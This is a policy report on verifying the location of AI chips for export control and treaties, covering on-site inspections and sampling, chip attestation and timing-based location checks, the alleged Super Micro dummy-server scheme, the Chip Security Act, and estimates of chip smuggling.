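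## Inspecting declared chips on site

An owner's declaration and a maker's shipment records can both place a server in a building it left months ago, so someone eventually has to check in person. Scher and Thiergart point out that visits to count chips need no new technology and could begin immediately if governments and owners let inspectors in. Avellar and Grunewald give a detailed procedure written for US export controls, and most of it would also suit a treaty.

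### From the rack map to the report

The operator first supplies an inventory with every serial number, a map of the racks, and logs showing when the chips arrived. For exported chips, it also supplies the license and the buyer's statement of what the chips are for. The operator names everyone who will accompany the inspectors and sends their credentials. Asking for all this before each visit would warn the operator that inspectors were coming, so it would be better to keep an up-to-date copy with the register. Inspectors could then arrive unannounced. Baker also favors short notice and random timing, to make cover-ups harder.

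On arrival, inspectors check identity documents against the list of names and post someone at the exits. In Baker's scheme, they examine anything taken out of the building or out of a room they have not yet reached, because staff could otherwise move chips ahead of them.

Inspectors then count the racks and servers. At the fictional Rotterdam site in the sample register entry, they should find 16 racks of four servers each. They also look for undeclared chips. Baker notes that these could be in plain sight among the declared servers, in a room that supposedly holds none, or in a secret room, so inspectors need to compare the building with its floor plan.

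Inspectors then draw serial numbers at random, go to the racks where those chips are listed, read the labels and test whether the chips are genuine and working. Many discrepancies will have ordinary explanations, such as a technician who replaced a module and forgot to log it. A chip that nobody can produce is more serious, and even one unexplained absence is a good reason to count every chip. If inspectors check 295 of 10,000 chips and find one missing, the best estimate is that 34 are missing in all, but the true number could plausibly be as high as 160.

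Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors take photographs that record the time and place, along with screenshots of the matching inventory entries. The final report would list the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, the explanations for them and the recommended follow-up. BIS could consult it when the operator next applies for a license.

### How many chips to check

Suppose *N* chips are on a site's list, *M* of them are missing, and inspectors check *n* at random. Each missing chip has a probability of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The probability that all *M* escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*M*. Setting this equal to *b*, the acceptable probability of failure, and solving for *n* gives

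*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*M*)).

If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing and the probability of failure is 5 percent, *n* is about 295. The exact answer is 294. The approximation is slightly higher because it treats the missing chips as independent of one another.

| Missing chips out of 10,000 | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 46 |
| 100 | 295 | 450 |
| 24 | 1,173 | 1,746 |
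| 10 | 2,589 | 3,690 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

Sampling detects large thefts well but is poor at catching small ones, and 24 H100s, or three servers, are enough for a covered cluster. To detect that 24 were missing, inspectors would have to check 1,173 chips scattered across about 790 of the site's 1,250 servers, so they might as well check every server.

Inspectors can make repeated visits instead of checking one large sample. A check of 100 chips has a 63 percent chance of catching a site where 1 percent of the chips are missing. Four such visits in a year raise the chance to 98 percent, as long as the chips stay missing and inspectors draw a new sample each time.

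These figures all assume that the operator cannot predict the sample. A sample of 295 will include, on average, only three of the 100 missing chips. An operator who saw the list the night before could bring those three back, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong. Even without seeing the list, staff could move the label with the requested serial number onto another chip if they had enough time between hearing the number and producing the chip.

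Inspectors should therefore wait until they have finished the count and secured the exits, then draw the numbers of the chips to check while inside the hall, a few at a time. They should also put a tamper-evident tag on each chip they have checked, so that nobody can present it again under another number. An operator may worry that inspectors will steer the selection toward sensitive racks. To prevent this, each side can write down a secret number before either reveals its own, and a program can use the sum to make the draw.

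### The dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed the Super Micro indictment, which alleges a fraud that targeted this kind of inspection. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarizes the case against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, then sent many of them on to China in unmarked boxes. At the treaty's price, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s.

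Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it appear the buyer had enough data-center space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* reports that, according to prosecutors, an auditor who should have been on site was elsewhere, enjoying himself at the buyer's expense.

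The Justice Department alleges that the defendants filled rented storage space with non-working replicas for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and that they staged thousands over the whole scheme. They used some of the same replicas again in December, when a Commerce Department officer came to inspect. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker before the visit using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald report that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

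Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists the four counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The charges against Liaw and Chang therefore remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

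### Checks that would have exposed them

The simplest check would have been to ask whether the buyer had enough electricity. Judging by CoreWeave's figures, 80,000 H100s need nearly 120 megawatts. A buyer without that much power was either storing expensive, fast-aging chips unused or no longer had them. Avellar and Grunewald similarly point out that even an inspector without a list of serial numbers can become suspicious if a building is too small for the chips a company has bought.

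They also recommend testing whether the equipment works. A replica would fail this test at once, but a warehouse may not have enough power to run real servers, since an eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts. Inspectors could choose a few servers at random and travel with them to a site that has enough power.

A working server could still be a different one from the one declared. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then confirming with attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. The inspector's laptop sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key, and the laptop checks the signature against the public key in the register. A recording of an earlier reply would fail this check because the number is new each time.

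Attestation proves that the real chip replied, but not that it is in the room. A small computer inside a dummy server could pass the random number over the internet to the real chip in China and return its answer. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the server from every network, opening it to look for a hidden radio, and connecting the laptop directly. They could also time the reply, as remote location checks do.

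A thief who extracted a chip's key could put it in a fake, a risk Scher and Thiergart raise about remote checks. To help detect fakes, the inspector can run a speed test by giving the chip a large calculation with a known answer, which a cheap processor with a stolen key would take far too long to finish. The test is also useful for A100s, which have no suitable key, although it shows only that some chip of the right speed is present. These checks don't help if the manufacturer is dishonest. A government that controlled its own chipmaker could have it put the same key into two chips and register only one.

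Inspectors can also check labels for lifted edges and traces of old glue, and compare the numbers on the box, the chassis and the chip's memory. They could add marks of their own. Some of the dummies from August reappeared in December, so an invisible mark from the first audit would have exposed them at the second, if Super Micro had told the Commerce Department what to look for.

Inspectors can check for impostors by comparing visitors with the names and credentials they received beforehand, and by calling the law firm on a number they looked up themselves. They could also ask to see recent footage from the site's cameras, which in this case would have shown the men with the hair dryer.

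An operator with several sites might show inspectors the same working chips at each one. Visiting all the sites on the same day would prevent this. Simultaneous visits are most valuable for older chips, because inspectors could recognize a newer chip shown twice by its key.

### Who inspects, and at what cost

Avellar and Grunewald consider three possible inspectors under export control: BIS, the exporter and an independent auditor. BIS has the authority but lacks staff and modern technology. Avellar and Grunewald think the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the agency in 2027 would not fully meet these needs. Exporters know their products well, but they profit from the sales they would be checking, and the Super Micro case shows how senior staff can undermine a compliance team.

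They therefore see most promise in private auditors accredited by BIS, though no accreditation system exists yet. Such auditors could also become too friendly with the companies they inspect, particularly if those companies choose and pay them. It would be safer for BIS to assign the auditors, rotate them and collect the fees itself.

A treaty between rivals needs a different arrangement, because neither the United States nor China would trust auditors accredited by the other. International inspectors could inspect the chips instead, and each country would probably want some of its own nationals on the teams visiting the other.

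Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspections, including interruptions to data centers, would be no higher than what states already accept for nuclear safeguards. That estimate assumes the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centers, so a treaty that also covered small clusters would cost more.

The invented list used earlier to show how the world's chips might be distributed has 14,310 sites. If four inspectors visited each site once a year and spent three days on it, including travel and paperwork, the work would take about 860 inspectors, each working 200 days a year. At $250,000 per inspector, this would cost $215 million a year, or nearly half of the BIS request. Small sites account for 12,000 of the visits, so moving their chips into fewer buildings would cut the cost sharply.

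### Video checks and requests to return a chip

Three other methods would reduce the need to travel. The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of how reliably each method would detect a violation, and lists some ways to cheat it.

| Method | Rating | How an operator could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Dummies, transferred labels, impostors |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | An AI-generated feed; real footage of dummies |
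| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | The same, or filming in another building |
| Request to return a named chip | High | A replica or relabeled chip; flying the real one back in time |

A "high" rating means that shell companies, smuggling brokers and even well-funded buyers linked to a state would find the method difficult to evade. A "medium" rating means that a sophisticated cheat could get around it. Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings are their own judgment, not the result of tests. The high rating for on-site inspection makes sense only if inspectors test the equipment, because people could use a hair dryer to prepare for a visit that only checked labels.

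For fixed video, the operator installs cameras that sign their footage with a built-in certificate, and each camera films at least one other camera. During a live session, the auditor asks staff to do something unscripted, which makes it harder to substitute an AI-generated feed. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest laser scanners, which detect movement independently of the cameras. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not for sale. The best commercial model that Avellar and Grunewald found has a certificate, but they could not confirm that it records the time or location.

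In a directed walkthrough, a staff member carries the camera and the auditor decides where to go. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then a code held up beside it. This suits sites that cannot install fixed cameras. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the camera sign the time and location, but a capable cheater could forge the location signal. One continuous shot from the street to the rack would be harder to fake than that signal.

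Dummy hardware can fool both methods, even when the footage is genuine. The auditor therefore needs a way to link the hardware on screen to the declared chip. One option is to have a named server attest over the network during the call, then ask someone to unplug it on camera. If the connection drops at the same moment, the server on screen is probably the one that attested. A helper could fake this by cutting a relayed connection by hand, but would struggle to do so for dozens of servers.

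For a return request, BIS would pick a chip at random by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it by established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check it and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because each office would need secure storage and people trained to spot fakes.

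They expect little disruption. One supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 GPUs each year, and they think return requests would add only a small fraction to routine replacements. But so few requests could easily miss a small diversion. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. Suppose BIS requested five more. If half the site's chips were gone, the five requests would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If 1 percent were gone, the chance would be only 5 percent. Return requests would therefore be very good at catching a buyer that had shipped nearly everything to China, but poor at catching an operator that had diverted a few servers.

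The deadline also gives a smuggler time to respond. Southern China is a few hours by air from Kuala Lumpur, so a smuggler could fly back the few chips BIS had asked for, provided the Chinese customer agreed to take them out of service. A 24-hour limit is safer than a 48-hour one. In some newer systems, technicians would have to remove a whole tray holding several chips, which would slow honest compliance as well.

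### What an operator may keep private

Inspectors checking only that chips are present do not need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies models, data and code as the information that most needs protection. An operator could reasonably withhold all three, along with the details of customers' work. Before a check, staff could move running jobs off the selected servers, disconnect those servers from the internal network and switch off nearby screens. They could also review the inspectors' photographs for trade secrets, as long as both sides kept a sealed copy of the originals.

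The operator should not be able to withhold serial numbers, repair logs, total power use or access to any room large enough to hold a server. Some companies and governments will object to having any inspectors near sensitive equipment. Baker responds that states accepted the same risk in nuclear inspections.

The layout of cables and cooling pipes may be a trade secret, but inspectors need to see how servers are connected. An operator could cover parts of a rack and leave the labels and outgoing network cables visible. In exchange, the operator should let inspectors measure the rack's power draw while its servers run at full load, since a draw above what the declared chips need could mean that the cover hides undeclared chips.

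## Checking chip locations remotely

An inspection shows where chips are on the day of the visit, but the operator could move them the following week. Regulators would like to check more often than they can visit. If a chip is switched on and connected to the internet, they can check its location remotely by timing how long it takes to respond to a message.

### How timing locates a chip

A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number, as it does for attestation during an inspection, and the server stops the clock when the reply arrives. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal travels out and back, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away for each millisecond on the clock.

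Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method with a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the chip is in Kuala Lumpur and the landmark is in Singapore, about 310 kilometers away, the reply takes at least 3.1 milliseconds. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so it might take 6. A 6-millisecond reply would mean the chip is within 600 kilometers of Singapore. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

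If the reply had taken 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 kilometers, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen. Network congestion can delay a reply, and an owner can delay one on purpose, but nobody can make a signal arrive sooner than the distance allows. A short delay therefore proves that the chip is near, but a long one leaves its location uncertain. Sending many messages and keeping the fastest reply reduces the uncertainty. So does using landmarks in several cities, because the chip must be within the measured distance of each one.

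Timing the reply also exposes a trick that could work against an inspector's laptop. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward the random number to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, but the detour would delay the reply by about 25 milliseconds.

Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber, so fiber speed is not quite a hard limit. A careful operator would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow signing is a bigger problem. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to produce a signature, the circle around the landmark widens by 1,000 kilometers at fiber speed. The chip should therefore sign the message and return it as soon as possible, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains.

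The secret key is the weakest point, because a stolen one would let a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips instead by hardware fingerprints, which are measurable differences between individual chips. The method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests, but these cannot show how well it would work on millions of chips.

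Timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to a Georgetown University estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). For the invented Rotterdam cluster in the sample register entry, timing could probably reveal a secret move to Antwerp, some 80 kilometers away, but not a move across town. That is usually enough for export control, where the main concern is whether chips have crossed a border, but under a halt on AI development, inspectors would need to know which building the chips are in.

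### Which chips can answer today

A chip can respond reliably to a location check only if it has a key that its owner cannot easily copy. Nvidia's technical description of its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, lists the chip generations the service supports.

| Nvidia generation | Secret key in the chip | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Can prove its identity through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and older | No | No | No |
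| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gap for Hopper matters a lot for chips already in use, because Hopper models make up more than half of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. Other companies' chips, which made up about a third of the computing power sold in the last quarter of 2025, need their own tools.

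An update could bring more chips into such a system. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that a software-only version was feasible and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that chips would need only a firmware update. Software on the server can pass the random number to the chip and send back the signed reply. Firmware, the code built into the hardware, can make signing faster and is harder for an owner to alter. Neither kind of update would help much with an A100, because an owner could copy a downloaded key.

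Owners have reasons to decline the update. They may have to take working servers offline to install it, and they get little in return for sending data to the manufacturer. IAPS suggests that regulators could one day combine location checks with controls that lock or slow a chip remotely, so an owner may see the first update as a step toward losing control. Manufacturers can pressure customers who want to buy more chips, but they have little influence over someone who bought second-hand.

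### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a crate cannot reply to a landmark. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to mainland China. A landmark could not distinguish those chips from chips in a secret Shenzhen data center that had cut its outside connections, because neither would reply. Even if the chips in Hong Kong were switched on, reply times might not reveal a move to Shenzhen, which is only about 20 miles from central Hong Kong.

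Some military agencies and companies with sensitive data keep their clusters air-gapped, or physically cut off from outside networks. Connecting one for a location check would break that isolation. Inspectors could instead visit in person, or leave a sealed landmark in the building that times the chips' replies over a local cable and stores the results until the inspectors return. They would then have to protect the landmark from tampering.

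A chip's silence can still be a useful lead if the regulator knows which chips should be responding. Suppose BIS tracked a million exported chips, and smugglers had disconnected 5,000 of them. If 1 percent of the others were also silent because of repairs, storage or network faults, 14,950 chips would be silent, only about a third of them smuggled. Sorting the list by holder would help, since 2,000 silent chips at one company are more suspicious than ten at each of 200 companies. The regulator would also need to set a deadline for explaining silence, or a smuggler could claim for years that the chips were in storage.

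### The Georgetown assessment

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed whether location checks would help enforce export controls. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compares methods on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise describes the comparison in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

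| Method | Basis for the location | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner ships a requested chip for checking | No |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches remotely | No |
| Inventory software | Electronic records of the hardware | No |
| GPS | Satellite signals | No |
| Network topology | The networks the chip connects to | No |
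| Timing | Delay in replies to trusted servers | Yes |

All the rejected methods fall short on security, and some also fail on accuracy or verifiability. GPS signals, for example, are weak indoors and fairly easy to fake. CSET is more skeptical of mail-in inspection than Avellar and Grunewald, who rated requests to return a named chip as highly reliable. CSET's view seems safer, given how much time the deadline leaves a smuggler.

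The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspection did not beat timing in any of them. Timing's advantage should grow as companies install more chips, because a landmark can check many chips while each inspector can visit a limited number of sites. But a late or missing reply is only a lead, and someone usually has to visit to find out what happened. CSET therefore recommends using timing to find suspicious cases and inspections to investigate them.

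CSET calls the cost of a timing system "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than the earlier IAPS estimate of under $1 million. Landmarks are ordinary servers, so they probably make up a small part of the total cost. A national system would also have to keep records current, get updates installed and pay staff to follow up leads.

The report recommends letting companies choose their own method at first, as long as it meets the four criteria. After a trial period, BIS could require whichever method worked best or continue to let companies choose. One organization should be responsible throughout for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and reporting when it is elsewhere. If that duty passed from seller to buyer, the record would become unreliable as soon as a chip reached a dishonest buyer. The responsible organization could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third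 party.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. If a chip designer ran them, it would be looking for evidence that could make it lose customers.

The researchers conclude that location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. The checks have limited accuracy, and because timing cannot show who is using a chip, they would miss the remote rentals that the new BIS rule covers. Feldgoise also told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

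### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia presented its monitoring service in December 2025 as an optional tool to help data centers avoid breakdowns. The customer installs a small program that sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia. The program cannot change how the chips work, and Nvidia promised to publish the program's code. The service also has newer chips sign a description of their configuration. Nvidia compares this with the expected values, daily or on request, to confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.

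By November 2026 Nvidia was using the tool to enforce its sales policy. Early that month, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It said it would also keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

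Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about 1.4 percent of the 7 million chips mentioned above, and a smaller share of what Nvidia has shipped by now. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing. If Nvidia applies the requirement only to new purchases, it could miss most of the chips neoclouds already have.

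*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that one reseller with customers in Malaysia said it would install the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. This is a good sign that companies that want to buy openly will comply, but smugglers' customers have no such incentive.

Nvidia's technical description explains how the service confirms that a chip is genuine, but not how it locates one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays. An outsider would need to know where the landmarks are and how Nvidia interprets a late reply before relying heavily on the results.

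### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarizes the bill as introduced. It would require security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorization. The original version would also have allowed, but not required, the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered chips, including each one's location and current user.

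The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, as far as practicable. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits, so a data center could comply without connecting to the internet. The department would choose which methods to accept.

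Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. The objection is sound, but the department could fix this by requiring unannounced visits in its rules. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026, the main requirement might not apply until December 2027.

The Act would apply to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that were already abroad and stayed with the same holder, or chips in the United States, where about 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up. The Act could make a register of future exports more reliable, but it would contribute little to a census of existing chips.

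The Act had not become law by early December 2026, but negotiators were considering it for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of bills restricting chip sales to China to the defense bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The item does not name the bills.

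### The industry's objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia representatives saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". MIT Technology Review first reported his account. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Nvidia's later decision to require a location tool is better evidence that some form of checking is feasible. It does not show that the tool would work against a determined smuggler, so the complaint that the method is untested still has some merit. CSET's proposed trial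 period is a reasonable response to that complaint.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The point about context is right, but it is an objection only to relying on location alone. The argument about scale applies mainly to continuous tracking, and export control could work with one reply a day from each server.

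Other critics worry that a tracking feature would give hackers or a foreign government a way into the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia said in its December 2025 announcement that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Supporters of the Act reply that a timed message reveals only a chip's approximate location, not the model or data it is processing. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects far more, including how heavily each chip is used, so it is hard for Nvidia to object to timed messages on privacy grounds.

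Security is a more serious worry for firmware. A flaw in an update installed on millions of chips could expose all of them, and a government might later demand extra functions. Publishing the code and having outside experts test it would reduce the risk from flaws. The risk of extra functions depends on who can approve later updates.

### What a manufacturer's tool proves to a rival state

Fleet Intelligence is of some use to BIS, which has legal power over Nvidia and can follow up with an audit. Beijing would learn much less from it, because the owner decides which chips to enroll and Nvidia checks the signatures on its own servers. An American company could enroll 1,000 chips and leave another 1,000 in the next hall unenrolled, and Washington could order Nvidia to change the results. American officials would have the same doubts about a similar tool run by Huawei. An operator certified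 by BIS would not satisfy Beijing.

The timing itself requires less trust in Nvidia. If China ran its own landmarks in or near the United States, sent its own random numbers and held the public key of every declared chip, it could work out each chip's maximum distance from the landmarks without relying on Nvidia's servers. It would still have to trust Nvidia that each key existed only inside the right chip. If Nvidia had given someone a copy of a key, the real chip could be somewhere else. Inspectors could look for this by running speed tests at a random sample of sites.

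With those safeguards, if all the working chips in Rotterdam replied promptly every day, inspectors would have good evidence that none had left the region since the last inspection, and could visit less often. They would still have to find any chips the operator had never declared.

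## Resold, repaired and smuggled chips

A chip's register entry is only as accurate as the report of its last sale, and auditors often lose track of chips when owners resell them.

### How chips leave their first owner

| Route | Who holds the chips next | What the records may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-in | A server maker or refurbisher | Where the refurbished chips go |
| Broker | Another company, often abroad | The real buyer, since the broker may never handle the hardware |
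| Online marketplace | Anyone who can pay | The buyer's identity and location |
| Insolvency of a cloud firm | Whoever buys from the liquidator | Serial numbers, if the staff who kept them have left |
| Seizure by a lender | The lender, then a buyer | The time between seizure and sale |
| Repair | A workshop, then the owner or a parts buyer | Which parts went into which module |
| Smuggling | A prohibited user | Everything after the last false document |

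Governments do not routinely count sales of used AI chips, and brokers seldom publish prices, but sales of new chips suggest how many could be resold. If sales grew 2.5-fold each year, the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 included about 5 million sold in 2024 and 12.6 million sold in 2025. Owners who replaced their chips after three years would dispose of the 2024 chips during 2027 and the 2025 chips during 2028. Some will wait longer, as Amazon has with its A100s, but the used market is likely to grow quickly just when officials would be trying to keep a new register up to date.

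Chinese repair firms keep chips working without the manufacturer's help. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in China specialized in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, mainly A100s and H100s, and that one in Shenzhen could repair up to 500 a month. If 9 percent of chips need repair each year, the rate implied by Meta's figures, that firm could handle the repairs for about 67,000 chips in use. Chinese companies bought many A100s legally before the United States banned their sale to China in 2022, but the ban covered the H100 before Nvidia shipped it in volume, so large numbers of H100s in a Chinese repair shop are good evidence of smuggling.

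### How many chips smugglers have moved

In a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Subtracting the 2024 estimate leaves more than 310,000 for 2025, but the two estimates may use different methods.

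Feldgoise told Tavenner that researchers base such totals on the more than ten smuggling schemes that indictments and news investigations have exposed. Together, those schemes set a minimum. CNAS and Epoch AI have published statistical models that build on them to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. The true total is twice the known amount if investigators have found half of all smuggling, and ten times the known amount if they have found a tenth. The evidence is not enough to tell which is closer.

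Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the estimate of 450,000 chips gives 0.7 to 3.6 H100-equivalents per chip. A Hopper chip counts as about 1 and a Blackwell chip as about 2.5, both within that range, so the two estimates are compatible.

The known cases are large enough to change these totals. The servers in the Super Micro indictment would amount to about 80,000 H100s at the treaty's price. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports a Singaporean charge over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, or about 7,300 chips if each server holds eight. A joint statement by the US Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) reports 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. A further case could involve more than 60,000 chips.

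### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based neocloud that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Its Malaysian subsidiary soon acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* traced most of them to the US branch of a Chinese company that the US government had already sanctioned for supplying technology to China's military.

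The imports are the best-documented part of the case. Thairath Online reports, based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. That was about 136,000 GPUs at an average of $34,000 each, and more than half were Blackwell chips.

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers and saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory* cites Bloomberg's finding that imports exceeded what Nvidia saw by tens of thousands of chips. For Blackwell alone, the gap would be more than 60,000. Those chips are unaccounted for in the balance equation, but they were not necessarily smuggled. Some could have been in storage or at sites Nvidia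 did not visit, and some could have been lawfully re-exported.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice give dates but no chip counts. They report that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Crypto News Navigator reports that another batch of Blackwell chips arrived in the autumn, so Nvidia's ban evidently did not stop supplies from every source.

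Two neighboring governments also looked into Megaspeed. *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry called its visits to the company's rented data centers routine and denied having cleared the company. The ministry is now working with customs officers to find out whether the chips left the country, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Malaysia is therefore trying to fill in the re-export term of the equation long after the chips arrived.

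Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's premises in 2026 at the FBI's request. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior official who said officers found no GPUs, but did find server racks that seemed not to have been unpacked. The official also alleged that most of Megaspeed's hardware probably went to Indonesia and that much of it continued to China, possibly by private jet. It is hard to believe that private jets carried the whole quantity. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 60,000 chips in complete servers would weigh nearly 1,000 metric tons. Ordinary air freight or shipping would be far more practical.

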